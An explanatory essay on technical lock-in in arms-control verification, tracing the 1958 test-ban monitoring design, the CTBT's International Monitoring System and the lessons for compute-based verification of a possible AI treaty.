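# Technical lock-in when verification systems are designed before treaty terms are settled

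## What is technical lock-in, and what gets fixed before a treaty exists?

Verification is how the parties to an agreement use monitoring data and other evidence to judge whether the others comply. In arms control, much of that evidence comes from equipment, such as the seismometers that record underground explosions. Proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on equipment, including features in the chips that train AI models. This equipment takes years to design and install, so governments and scientists sometimes start before negotiators have agreed on what the treaty will prohibit. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War designed a monitoring network for a nuclear test ban that did not yet exist.

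Designing a verification system before treaty terms are settled risks technical lock-in, where later decisions follow an early technical choice because changing it has become too costly or contentious, even though people know of a better one. The choice might be a type of sensor, a station site, a number in a specification or a chip feature. But waiting also has a drawback, because without verification states can miss deals they would otherwise want, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason to defect.

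### From a treaty's aim to an instrument

Several steps separate a treaty's purpose from what an instrument records. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), for example, is meant to constrain the development and improvement of nuclear weapons, a purpose that *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Aust, Asada and colleagues, 2008) finds in the preamble. Nobody outside a weapons laboratory can watch a design improve, so Article I prohibits something more visible, the nuclear explosion. An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, stations record them, and analysts calculate a magnitude from the recordings. An AI treaty would need a similar chain from purpose to measurement.

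| Step | Nuclear test ban | Possible AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Constrain the development of nuclear weapons | Prevent harm from dangerous capabilities |
| Scope (what the treaty prohibits or limits) | Nuclear explosions | Training a model with a dangerous capability without approval |
| Measured quantity | Seismic magnitude | Training FLOP |
| Threshold | The magnitude above which the network should detect an event | The number of FLOP above which a rule applies |
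| Instrument | Seismic station | Log kept by an AI chip |

Yield is the energy of a nuclear explosion, given in tons or kilotons of TNT equivalent. Seismologists estimate it indirectly, from ground motion. They correct the size of the motion at each station for distance and express the result as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale, where one step up means ten times the motion. They then convert magnitude to yield using a relation of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the local geology. An explosion in hard, wet rock shakes the ground more than an equal explosion in dry, porous rock, so the same magnitude can correspond to quite different yields.

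FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs on numbers during training. A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOP needed to train a language model as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do, and the relationship between the two changes as training methods improve.

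A threshold can be a legal limit or a measure of monitoring performance. The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, so a magnitude threshold describes only how well the monitoring network performs. By contrast, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Baker (2023) describes it in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, banned explosions above a certain release of energy, which made the threshold part of the law. Better stations can lower a detection threshold without any change to the treaty, but a legal threshold changes only if the parties agree.

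### The test-ban treaty and its network

The CTBT opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports that 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, most recently Tonga in July 2026. The treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) is a planned network of 337 facilities that record seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing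 for the treaty, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that more than 90% of the system was ready.

Aust and colleagues explain that Article IV of the treaty requires a verification regime that works on the day the treaty enters into force, so states had to build the stations first. On-site inspections cannot begin until then. Inspectors can only rehearse them, as about 250 experts did in the Namibian desert in November 2026 (Africanews, *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026).

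### Path dependence

The idea of lock-in comes from economics, where the best-known example is the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still use a layout that an inventor arranged in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the metal typebars from jamming. Other designs had solved the jamming problem by the 1890s, but the industry settled on QWERTY that decade anyway. David's explanation has three parts. First, a keyboard was worth little without typists who knew it, which he called technical interrelatedness. Second, the whole system had an economy of scale, because each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to buy, and each machine made the layout more attractive to learn. Third, retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David called such a sequence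 path-dependent, meaning that events far in the past, some of them accidents, can strongly influence the eventual outcome.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put the argument into a general model in which technologies improve as more people adopt them. Puffert, in *path dependence*, a survey of the debate, reproduces one of Arthur's numerical cases. Technique A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions. Technique B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The two would be equal after 30 adoptions, and after 90, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But the first adopter picks A because it is worth more at the time, which makes A even more attractive to the next adopter. Each adopter makes a sensible choice, yet B never gets the 30 adoptions it needs.

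Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this reasoning in the 1990s. In Puffert's account, they argued that people with foresight and a way to coordinate would escape lock-in. For example, the owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. They also argued that if nobody finds switching worth the cost, the old technique is the best one available once that cost is counted. They found that the experiments behind the claims for the rival Dvorak typewriter keyboard were dubious, and that ergonomic studies gave it an advantage of only two to six percent. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when techniques are new, which is when the choice matters most.

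Some parts of this explanation apply to treaties better than others. The market part applies poorly because a monitoring network doesn't have many buyers choosing one after another, and the states that pay for it meet regularly and can coordinate. Interrelatedness and sunk investment fit better. Stations, data links, analysts' software and legal text all have to work together, and a government that has paid for a station will want a reason to move it. Treaties also present an obstacle that typewriters didn't, since a proposal to change one technical detail can reopen a bargain that took years to reach.

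Puffert also distinguishes lock-in from the tendency to keep old equipment because it has already been paid for, which lasts only as long as the equipment does. None of the original gauge-specific railway equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the gauge survives because each new wheel set had to fit the existing track and each new track had to fit the existing wheels. A data format or numerical threshold that every replacement must match is more like the gauge than like an ageing seismometer, which is simply old equipment.

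### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling technology. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but too little is known about its effects then to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in words quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For a verification system, the missing knowledge includes the treaty's terms, so designers have the most freedom before the negotiators decide, when they know least about what they should be designing for.

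Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, and he looked for features that raise it, which Genus and Stirling list as long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The International Monitoring System (IMS) has at least two of these, the long lead time and the specialised infrastructure. Work on the network began in 1997, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, and some of it remains unfinished almost three decades later. But the IMS consists of hundreds of separate facilities, and Collingridge thought systems of many small units were easier to correct than systems of a few large ones.

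The dilemma is a tension that societies can sometimes overcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many cases where societies did control new technologies, especially where the technology was new but the physical mechanism of harm was familiar. Control was less successful for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". If that pattern extends to verification, early choices should be safer for a test ban than for AI, because the way an explosion shakes rock does not depend on the treaty's terms, while the FLOP used in training has no comparably stable relation to dangerous capabilities.

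### Three ways an early design can do harm

An early design can narrow the treaty's scope. If a monitoring network can reliably detect only explosions above a certain magnitude, negotiators who will not ban what they cannot verify might permit smaller ones, making the network's detection threshold a term of the treaty. Similarly, if chips could log AI training but not the everyday running of finished models, a treaty might exclude it for that reason alone.

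A verification system can also measure the wrong quantity. Its scope may be exactly what the parties wanted, but the quantity it measures may no longer track what they meant to control. Baker considers a rule requiring an independent auditor to approve training runs above a high compute threshold in advance, and notes that the threshold should ideally be updated as better algorithms reduce the compute that high-risk development requires. If the threshold stayed fixed, the system could count FLOP accurately and still miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

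Equipment can also become obsolete before anyone uses it for its legal purpose. If a treaty takes decades to come into effect, a system built for it may contain parts that no manufacturer still supports, or may fall behind what seismologists or chip designers can do elsewhere.

The harms call for different remedies. New seismometers fix obsolescence but don't correct a treaty that permits small explosions, and a more secure chip log doesn't help if FLOP was the wrong thing to record. These harms are also not always cases of lock-in, since equipment can grow old simply because nobody paid to replace it.

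### The opposite possibility

Early technical work may widen the range of agreements states can reach. Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. They write that new ways of verifying missiles had expanded the realistic options for arms control and eventually made such agreements possible. Baker goes further and recommends deliberately building an incomplete verification system for AI, with authorities and precedents that would let states close its gaps quickly once they want to. He observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems came after weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all the nuclear facilities in a state, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of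 long-range ones.

This is a serious argument, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving in the years before 1987, so the progress cannot be credited to verification methods alone. Nuclear inspections did grow from a weak system into a stronger one, but only after the weak system had failed. By Baker's own account, policymakers greatly strengthened it after Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

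A single network of stations might make a ban politically possible and also influence what the ban covers. The resulting treaty is best compared with the one states would have reached without the early design. If they would have reached none, even a narrowed treaty is a gain.

### A test for lock-in

An old design that is still in use proves very little, since people also keep designs that work. A case counts as technical lock-in only if it meets three conditions:

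1. The people who could have changed the design knew of a better option.
2. Change was possible in principle, both technically and legally.
3. The earlier choice is what prevented the change, and not a shortage of money, a political dispute about something else or a reasonable judgement that the old design was good enough.

The typewriter, the most famous example of lock-in, shows how demanding these conditions are, because it may fail the first one. If Dvorak's advantage was only a few percent, it is doubtful that anyone was passing up a much better option. The typewriter does better on the other conditions. David mentions a 1980s computer with a built-in switch to the Dvorak layout, so change was possible, and the mass of trained QWERTY typists is a plausible obstacle that came directly from the earlier choice.

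The test is more lenient in one respect than Liebowitz and Margolis would like. It counts a case as lock-in even if replacing the design would cost more than the replacement is worth, as long as the early choice created that cost. Liebowitz and Margolis would see no inefficiency in such a case, but the test includes it because people designing a system today can choose a design that will be cheaper to replace.

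The third condition will usually be the hardest to establish. In a later reply to his critics, David accepted that judging how much path dependence mattered involves difficult questions about what would have happened otherwise. For a treaty, the best evidence would be a record of negotiators rejecting an option because the existing system could not handle it, or of states refusing an upgrade because of what they had already built or agreed. The CTBT's nine missing ratifications explain why the treaty is not yet in force, but they do not show that the design of the IMS caused the delay.

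## What happened to the test-ban monitoring design agreed in 1958?

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide network for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only nuclear powers at the time, did not start negotiating a ban until 31 October. Nobody built the network, but its design affected the negotiations for about four years, so the case shows whether an agreed specification can cause lock-in without any equipment.

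### The dispute over what should come first

The United States wanted a working control system before it signed anything, because it feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, could test in secret. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and claimed that inspections without a treaty would help American spies. In June 1957 it agreed to accept control posts on its territory. But it still refused to hold technical talks until the two sides had settled the length and conditions of a testing halt (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966).

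The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave way in May 1958 and agreed to technical talks, after President Eisenhower told him that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that Moscow took this to mean the talks were a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington took it to mean they would show whether a treaty was feasible. Each government chose its delegation accordingly. The United States sent scientists, with three fairly junior diplomats as observers, and the Soviet Union included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

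The Conference of Experts spent its first two days on one dispute. According to Scoville in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, his account for American intelligence officers, the Soviets wanted a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They dropped the demand after asking for a day's delay, which Scoville thought they used to get instructions.

### One explosion and one rule

The experts had little trouble with tests in the air or the ocean. Underground tests were harder, because a deep explosion traps its radioactive debris and only the seismic waves escape. The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American RAINIER test of September 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected RAINIER no farther than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres,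 based on a recording in Alaska. But Richards and Zavales note that the Alaskan recording shows many other signals of about the same size in the same 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to RAINIER's.

A network therefore has to identify events as well as detect them, and the experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. The method uses the direction in which the ground first moves when the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, arrives. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every station should move up first. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should move down first. One clear downward first motion rules out an explosion, but upward motion at every station doesn't rule out an earthquake, because there may be no station where the ground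 would have moved down.

The rule needs stations on several sides of an event, all close enough to record the first motion above the background noise. The experts agreed that at least five stations should get a strong signal, which they thought would be enough to identify 90% of earthquakes. Smaller explosions produce weaker signals, so the number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion the network was supposed to identify.

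| Proposal | Size of network | Basis or claimed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 posts | Spacing suited to hearing tests in the atmosphere; existing seismic stations would cover underground tests |
| American | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British, which the conference adopted | 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships | Identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more, and a few at 1 kiloton |

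Western scientists would not rely on existing Soviet stations, because switching a few wires in a seismograph makes it record upward motion as downward. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, would not accept the 650 stations needed for a 1-kiloton design. According to Scoville, the Western side then suggested designing for 5 kilotons instead. The Soviet design for 5 kilotons had 130 posts, but the Soviet delegation accepted the Western number just before the conference ended. This meant 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union, each with at least 30 staff. The two sides therefore settled on 5 kilotons because they could both accept the size of the network, not because they had judged which tests mattered militarily.

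The network would still leave 20 to 100 events of 5 kilotons or more unidentified each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to find out what had happened. The experts did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted to decide case by case and to hold a veto.

Jacobson and Stein find the process rather casual. The experts recommended a worldwide network for detecting underground explosions based on data from one test, but refused to recommend a system for explosions at very high altitude, for which they had no test data. By 30 August newspapers were printing the network's numbers, as in the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* (1958).

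### New data from Nevada

In October 1958, just before the treaty negotiations opened, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series. Several of the tests were underground, and these showed that RAINIER had been a poor guide. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, which records a meeting of senior officials on 30 December, includes the main results. The largest seismic signals were only about 60% of the size expected from RAINIER, and the first motion was harder to see at distances above 2,000 kilometres. American seismologists concluded that what the experts had claimed for 5 kilotons was true only at about 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told the meeting that the network could still detect explosions nearly as well as before, but the main problem was identifying them.

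Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so if a 5-kiloton explosion has a lower magnitude than expected, many more earthquakes look like it. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, compared with the 20 to 100 estimated in Geneva.

The officials asked a panel whether the network could do better "without increasing the number of manned control posts in the system". The panel, led by Lloyd Berkner, reported in March 1959 that it could. Using 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10 would improve the signal-to-noise ratio about threefold, because averaging reduces random noise by the square root of the number of instruments. Small unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart could identify 98% of events at 1 kiloton.

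A theory from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, was even more discouraging. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this technique, cavity decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a 1-kiloton one.

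Berkner's panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Tests with chemical explosives in 1960 broadly supported the theory, though they reduced the signal by a factor of less than 300. Richards and Zavales describe an American project to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton test, at a planned cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not begun construction.

### Moscow's refusal to reopen the design

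James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, gave the Hardtack results to Tsarapkin on 5 January 1959, and two days later proposed a working group to study them. Tsarapkin refused. According to Jacobson and Stein, he argued that new information could always turn up and that political negotiations needed a fixed basis, in this case the experts' report. He said the control organisation, once established, could deal with the new data. He had a point, because a government can't easily sign a treaty that starts with 20 inspections a year on its territory and might later require several hundred.

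The Soviet Union held this position until November 1959, when it sent scientists to discuss the data. Drawing mainly on the verbatim records of these talks, Barth finds in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Fedorov treated the 1958 report as legally binding. The Soviet scientists rejected the Hardtack measurements partly because the American seismographs were not the type the report specified. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph, including the Soviet ones, met the specification.

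The two sides also disagreed about how to convert yield to magnitude. The American formula was *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* and the Soviet formula was *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The formulas nearly agree for a 20-kiloton explosion, giving 4.95 and 5.07, but for 1 kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. This gap contributed to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were larger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The American estimate was 25,000, and the final Soviet report gave 3,000.

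Some of the disagreement was about which stations to count. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, a layer in the Earth's upper mantle spreads the seismic waves out and weakens them. The Americans included stations in this "shadow zone", but the Soviet scientists left them out, which raised the average magnitude. The talks ended without a joint statement, and the participants agreed only on a report of the proceedings. It had one annex of shared recommendations for improvements and three more giving the separate Soviet, British and American views.

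### A ban shaped by the network

If the network could not identify small underground tests, the treaty could leave them out. The Atomic Energy Commission had already recommended this in December 1958, writing in a letter attached to the State Department's record that "only those tests which are detectable and identifiable are to be prohibited by treaty". In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a ban covering only the ocean and the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, but Khrushchev rejected it.

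In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere and underwater, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts believed this magnitude corresponded to 19 or 20 kilotons, about the yield at which they now thought the 1958 network would work reliably. The proposal thus limited the underground ban to tests the network could identify, an example of how early design can narrow a treaty's scope. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and would not accept the American quota of about 20 inspections a year.

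The magnitude 4.75 threshold would also have held the Soviet Union to about a quarter of the yield it allowed the United States, a problem that neither side understood. Magnitude depends on the rock as well as the yield, and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test. At its later test site in eastern Kazakhstan, the formula relating magnitude to yield in kilotons turned out to be *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so magnitude 4.75 corresponds to only about 2.5 kilotons there, compared with about 10 kilotons in Nevada.

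An early hint of the difference came in March 1960, when Soviet scientists reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had produced waves equivalent to 5 kilotons under RAINIER conditions. Latter did not believe them. The Americans saw the effect themselves in December 1961, when a 3-kiloton test in New Mexico salt produced larger signals than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. In 1962 the United States dropped the magnitude threshold because magnitude was too difficult to determine.

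### The end of the network and the treaty of 1963

The 1958 design remained the starting point for some time. In September 1960 the British delegate was still proposing 180 control posts, to be set up over six years, according to the press report *Control Posts Considered*. The Western draft treaty of April 1961 defined its monitoring system by reference to the experts' reports. All three nuclear powers would have had to agree to any change in the specifications.

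Then the West abandoned the design. Its draft comprehensive treaty of August 1962 relied on stations that each country would run itself under international supervision, with fewer in the Soviet Union than the 19 previously planned. American research had made this possible. Seismometers in deep boreholes improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten, and better records cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Moscow rejected the draft because it still required on-site inspections.

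After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two sides moved closer. In their letters, Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union and Khrushchev offered two or three. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, the gap in early 1963 was between seven and three inspections, and both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Richards and Zavales instead give seven and three as the numbers of sealed automatic stations that might operate on Soviet territory. They add that Congress might well have rejected a comprehensive ban even if the negotiators had agreed on inspections.

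In July 1963 the negotiators tried once more for a comprehensive ban and gave up within days. They agreed instead on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It bans underground tests only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty has no verification system, so each country was to rely on its own means of detection. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

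### How well would the network have worked?

The network agreed in 1958 would have worked much better than the Americans thought, at least at detecting explosions. Richards and Zavales compare it with networks that seismologists actually built, and conclude that it could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3. The United States had wanted magnitude 4, so the network could have detected signals ten times weaker than required. The comparison is indirect because the 1958 network was never built. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history of test-ban verification, repeats the conclusion but does not test it independently.

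The design's method for identifying explosions was much worse than its network. It relied on whether the ground moved up or down first, which is often impossible to tell because P-waves can grow gradually out of the background noise. A better method used surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth rather than through it. For P-waves of the same size, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger than an explosion's. Seismologists worked this out too late for the 1963 treaty.

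By the late 1960s seismologists could identify events down to about magnitude 4.5. About 90% of these were clearly earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and seismologists could classify the rest by their surface waves. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, but the actual number turned out to be about zero.

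Reopening the design in 1959 was still reasonable, because the new data were better than data from the RAINIER test alone. But the revised estimates turned out to be far too pessimistic. Tsarapkin correctly argued that scientific progress would make identification easier, even though the report he was defending relied on a poor method.

### Was this lock-in?

The case meets the first two conditions for technical lock-in. By March 1959 the Americans knew of a better design from Berkner's panel, although nobody yet had the surface-wave method. Change was also possible, since nobody had built a station or signed a treaty.

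It is much less clear whether the 1958 agreement prevented the change, though there is some direct evidence that it did. Tsarapkin cited the experts' report when he refused to discuss the new data, and Jacobson and Stein call this dispute a major stumbling block. The Americans also felt bound by the design, since they told their own panel not to add manned posts. At the December meeting, one White House official warned that the American public saw the Geneva report as authoritative.

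But politics explains more of what happened. The new data implied a need for more inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had reason to resist whatever the experts had agreed in 1958. Barth finds that the scientists in the 1959 talks divided entirely by nationality. The physicist Hans Bethe strongly supported arms control, yet he defended the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed a test ban. The scientists could still have disagreed honestly, because the data were uncertain enough to support both readings. Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

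Both governments also gave up parts of the design when it suited them. The Soviet Union accepted a magnitude threshold in 1960, although the experts' report was meant for a complete ban. The West dropped the network in 1962, but the argument over inspections continued. The 1958 agreement probably delayed a technical discussion by ten months and kept an old network in the draft treaties for longer than was justified, but it is unlikely to be why underground tests stayed legal.

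The CTBT's seismic network has the same number of stations as the 1958 design, 170 (50 primary and 120 auxiliary). This looks like a coincidence, because the Group of Scientific Experts, which began work on a new system in 1976, had instructions to choose from existing and planned stations.

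## Did the design of the test-ban network limit what the 1996 treaty bans?

By the time negotiations on the CTBT began in January 1994, seismologists had been planning a network for it for more than seventeen years. If early designs tend to narrow treaties, there was plenty of time for that to happen here. But the negotiators banned all nuclear explosions, including some far too small for the network to identify. They could have limited the ban to explosions the network would be able to identify, an approach the United States had proposed in 1960.

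### The Group of Scientific Experts

The seismologists belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. Two Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, came up with the idea for the group. Console writes that an expert meeting in 1973 convinced them that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete, and that the work needed a permanent group with a political mandate. The Geneva disarmament conference created one in July 1976. It asked the group to select stations, plan how they would send their data and describe the centres that would process it. None of these tasks required deciding what a treaty should ban. Experts came from both Cold War blocs and from countries outside them, such as India and Egypt.

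The first plan suited the communications of the 1970s by dividing the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. Level II was mainly the recorded waveform, which was far too large to send routinely, so a centre would request it only for events of particular interest. In small trials in 1978, analysts read the measurements off the seismograms by eye and sent them by telex over the network that weather services used.

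The group then ran three worldwide tests, each known as a GSETT (Group of Scientific Experts Technical Test).

| Test | What the stations sent | Where analysts processed it |
|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 (1984) | Level I measurements, mostly over weather-service links | Experimental centres, in a simple first version |
| GSETT-2 (1991) | Measurements and waveforms, over faster links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
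| GSETT-3 (1995–2000) | Real-time data from primary stations, and data on request from auxiliary stations | One prototype centre in Arlington |

The group changed its plans considerably between these tests. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms as well as measurements, and five years later the participants in GSETT-2 did so on a large scale. The group proposed a system of several data centres in 1987, tried it in 1991, and then replaced it with a single centre, which removed the need to reconcile four sets of results. The changes were fairly easy to make because no treaty yet described the network. Governments also gave the group long mandates and let it choose its own leaders, so it could use what it learned from one test to plan the next.

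GSETT-3 was the first test to resemble a working verification system. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, reported after the first year that its stated aims included a system that could "evolve and adapt" to later requirements. By January 1996, 45 countries were providing data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. But station coverage was uneven, some communication links were inadequate, and persuading countries to take part had taken much longer than expected. Ringdal concluded that the most valuable stations would be arrays, which combine the signals from many seismometers at one quiet site.

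### What the negotiators took over and what they added

The seismic part of the IMS is nearly a copy of the network used in the GSETT-3 experiment. Ringdal described a network of about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations, and the treaty lists 50 primary and 120 auxiliary. Most of the proposed primary stations were already part of GSETT-3. The prototype centre kept running until February 2000, and by then its analysts had published reviewed bulletins covering 99,212 events. Its software then moved to the permanent centre in Vienna.

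A seismic network covers the atmosphere and the oceans poorly, so the negotiators added three other networks. Eleven hydroacoustic stations detect underwater explosions, 60 infrasound stations detect low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 radionuclide stations, supported by 16 laboratories, collect radioactive particles and gases. Seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a chemical explosion of the same energy shakes the ground in much the same way. The radionuclide stations can provide that evidence.

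The hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide networks had not been developed through a twenty-year experiment, as the seismic network had. The negotiators modelled them on the seismic network, and in early 1996 Ringdal still considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies. But the ban covered every environment despite the other networks' late start. GSETT-3's data system was flexible enough to handle the new kinds of data, and Console reports that the prototype centre eventually collected data from more than 200 facilities of all four types.

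China also wanted the IMS to include satellites, which can detect the bright flash of a nuclear explosion in the air, and ground receivers, which can pick up its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio waves. Other states objected, mainly because satellites were expensive and because lightning also produces radio pulses, which would cause false alarms. The negotiators left both technologies out, but in Article IV the parties undertake to examine their potential for later use. Corden, who defended the treaty in a 2013 article, points out that a state can also rely on evidence from its own satellites when it requests an on-site inspection.

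The network's expected performance seems to have influenced one term of the treaty. GSETT-3 was supposed to show that the network could locate an event to within 1,000 square kilometres, and the treaty limits an on-site inspection to an area of the same size. The match suggests that the negotiators expected inspectors to use the network's data to decide where to go, though it doesn't show which number came first. The limit affects how inspectors work and doesn't change what the treaty bans.

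### A one-kiloton network and a zero-yield ban

The experts who designed the IMS wanted a network that could identify an explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, provided nobody tried to conceal it. This was a working goal that never became a treaty term, so it has no formal date, but the experts in Geneva were using it by early 1995.

At that point the nuclear powers had not yet agreed to ban all tests. In private they were discussing exemptions for small tests, with proposed limits ranging from about four pounds of TNT equivalent, which the United States favoured, to hundreds of tons. France announced on 10 August 1995 that it would accept a ban without exemptions, and President Clinton did the same for the United States the next day. Britain followed in September and Russia in October. The main powers therefore accepted a zero-yield ban after the experts had settled on one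 kiloton for the network, and they knew that the network would not detect the smallest tests.

The argument over exemptions was mainly about maintaining warheads, not about detection. Weapons laboratories wanted small tests to check that existing warheads still worked. Clinton decided against them after independent scientists advised his government that it could maintain its warheads without such tests. If the network had determined the treaty's scope, the obvious compromise would have been a legal threshold near one kiloton. On this evidence, the network's design did not narrow the ban.

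A zero-yield ban is easier to verify than a low threshold in one respect, because an accuser would only have to prove that a nuclear explosion had happened. Under a threshold of ten tons, for example, the accuser would also have to prove that the explosion was larger than ten tons.

But zero has a technical meaning, and no seismometer can confirm that a test meets it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the negotiating parties understood the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission, so the reaction grows. The treaty permits subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out. The smallest banned tests, called hydronuclear tests, release less nuclear energy than the chemical explosive that sets them off, and from a distance they look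 the same as permitted subcritical experiments.

The treaty therefore bans a range of small tests that the network cannot identify. This is hard to call lock-in, because nobody in 1995 knew of a network that could have monitored a ban down to zero. More stations would have narrowed the range but not eliminated it. The range still matters, because one government can accuse another of a test within it and the network's data may not show who is right.

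### The event of 22 June 2020

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made such an accusation at the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had hidden them by decoupling (setting them off in large cavities). He also said that China had prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons", which is not a claim that it had carried out tests of that size.

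The CTBTO, which runs the IMS, stated in October 2025 that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). On the day of DiNanno's speech, it made the more modest claim that the IMS could detect explosions of about 500 tons and above, and said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February, in answer to more questions, it disclosed that the stations had recorded two very small seismic events on 22 June 2020, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the CTBTO could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

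The two February statements are consistent if detecting an event is distinguished from identifying it, as was necessary in 1958. The October claim was too strong. A 500-ton capability is better than the one-kiloton goal, but it falls far short of detecting every explosion everywhere.

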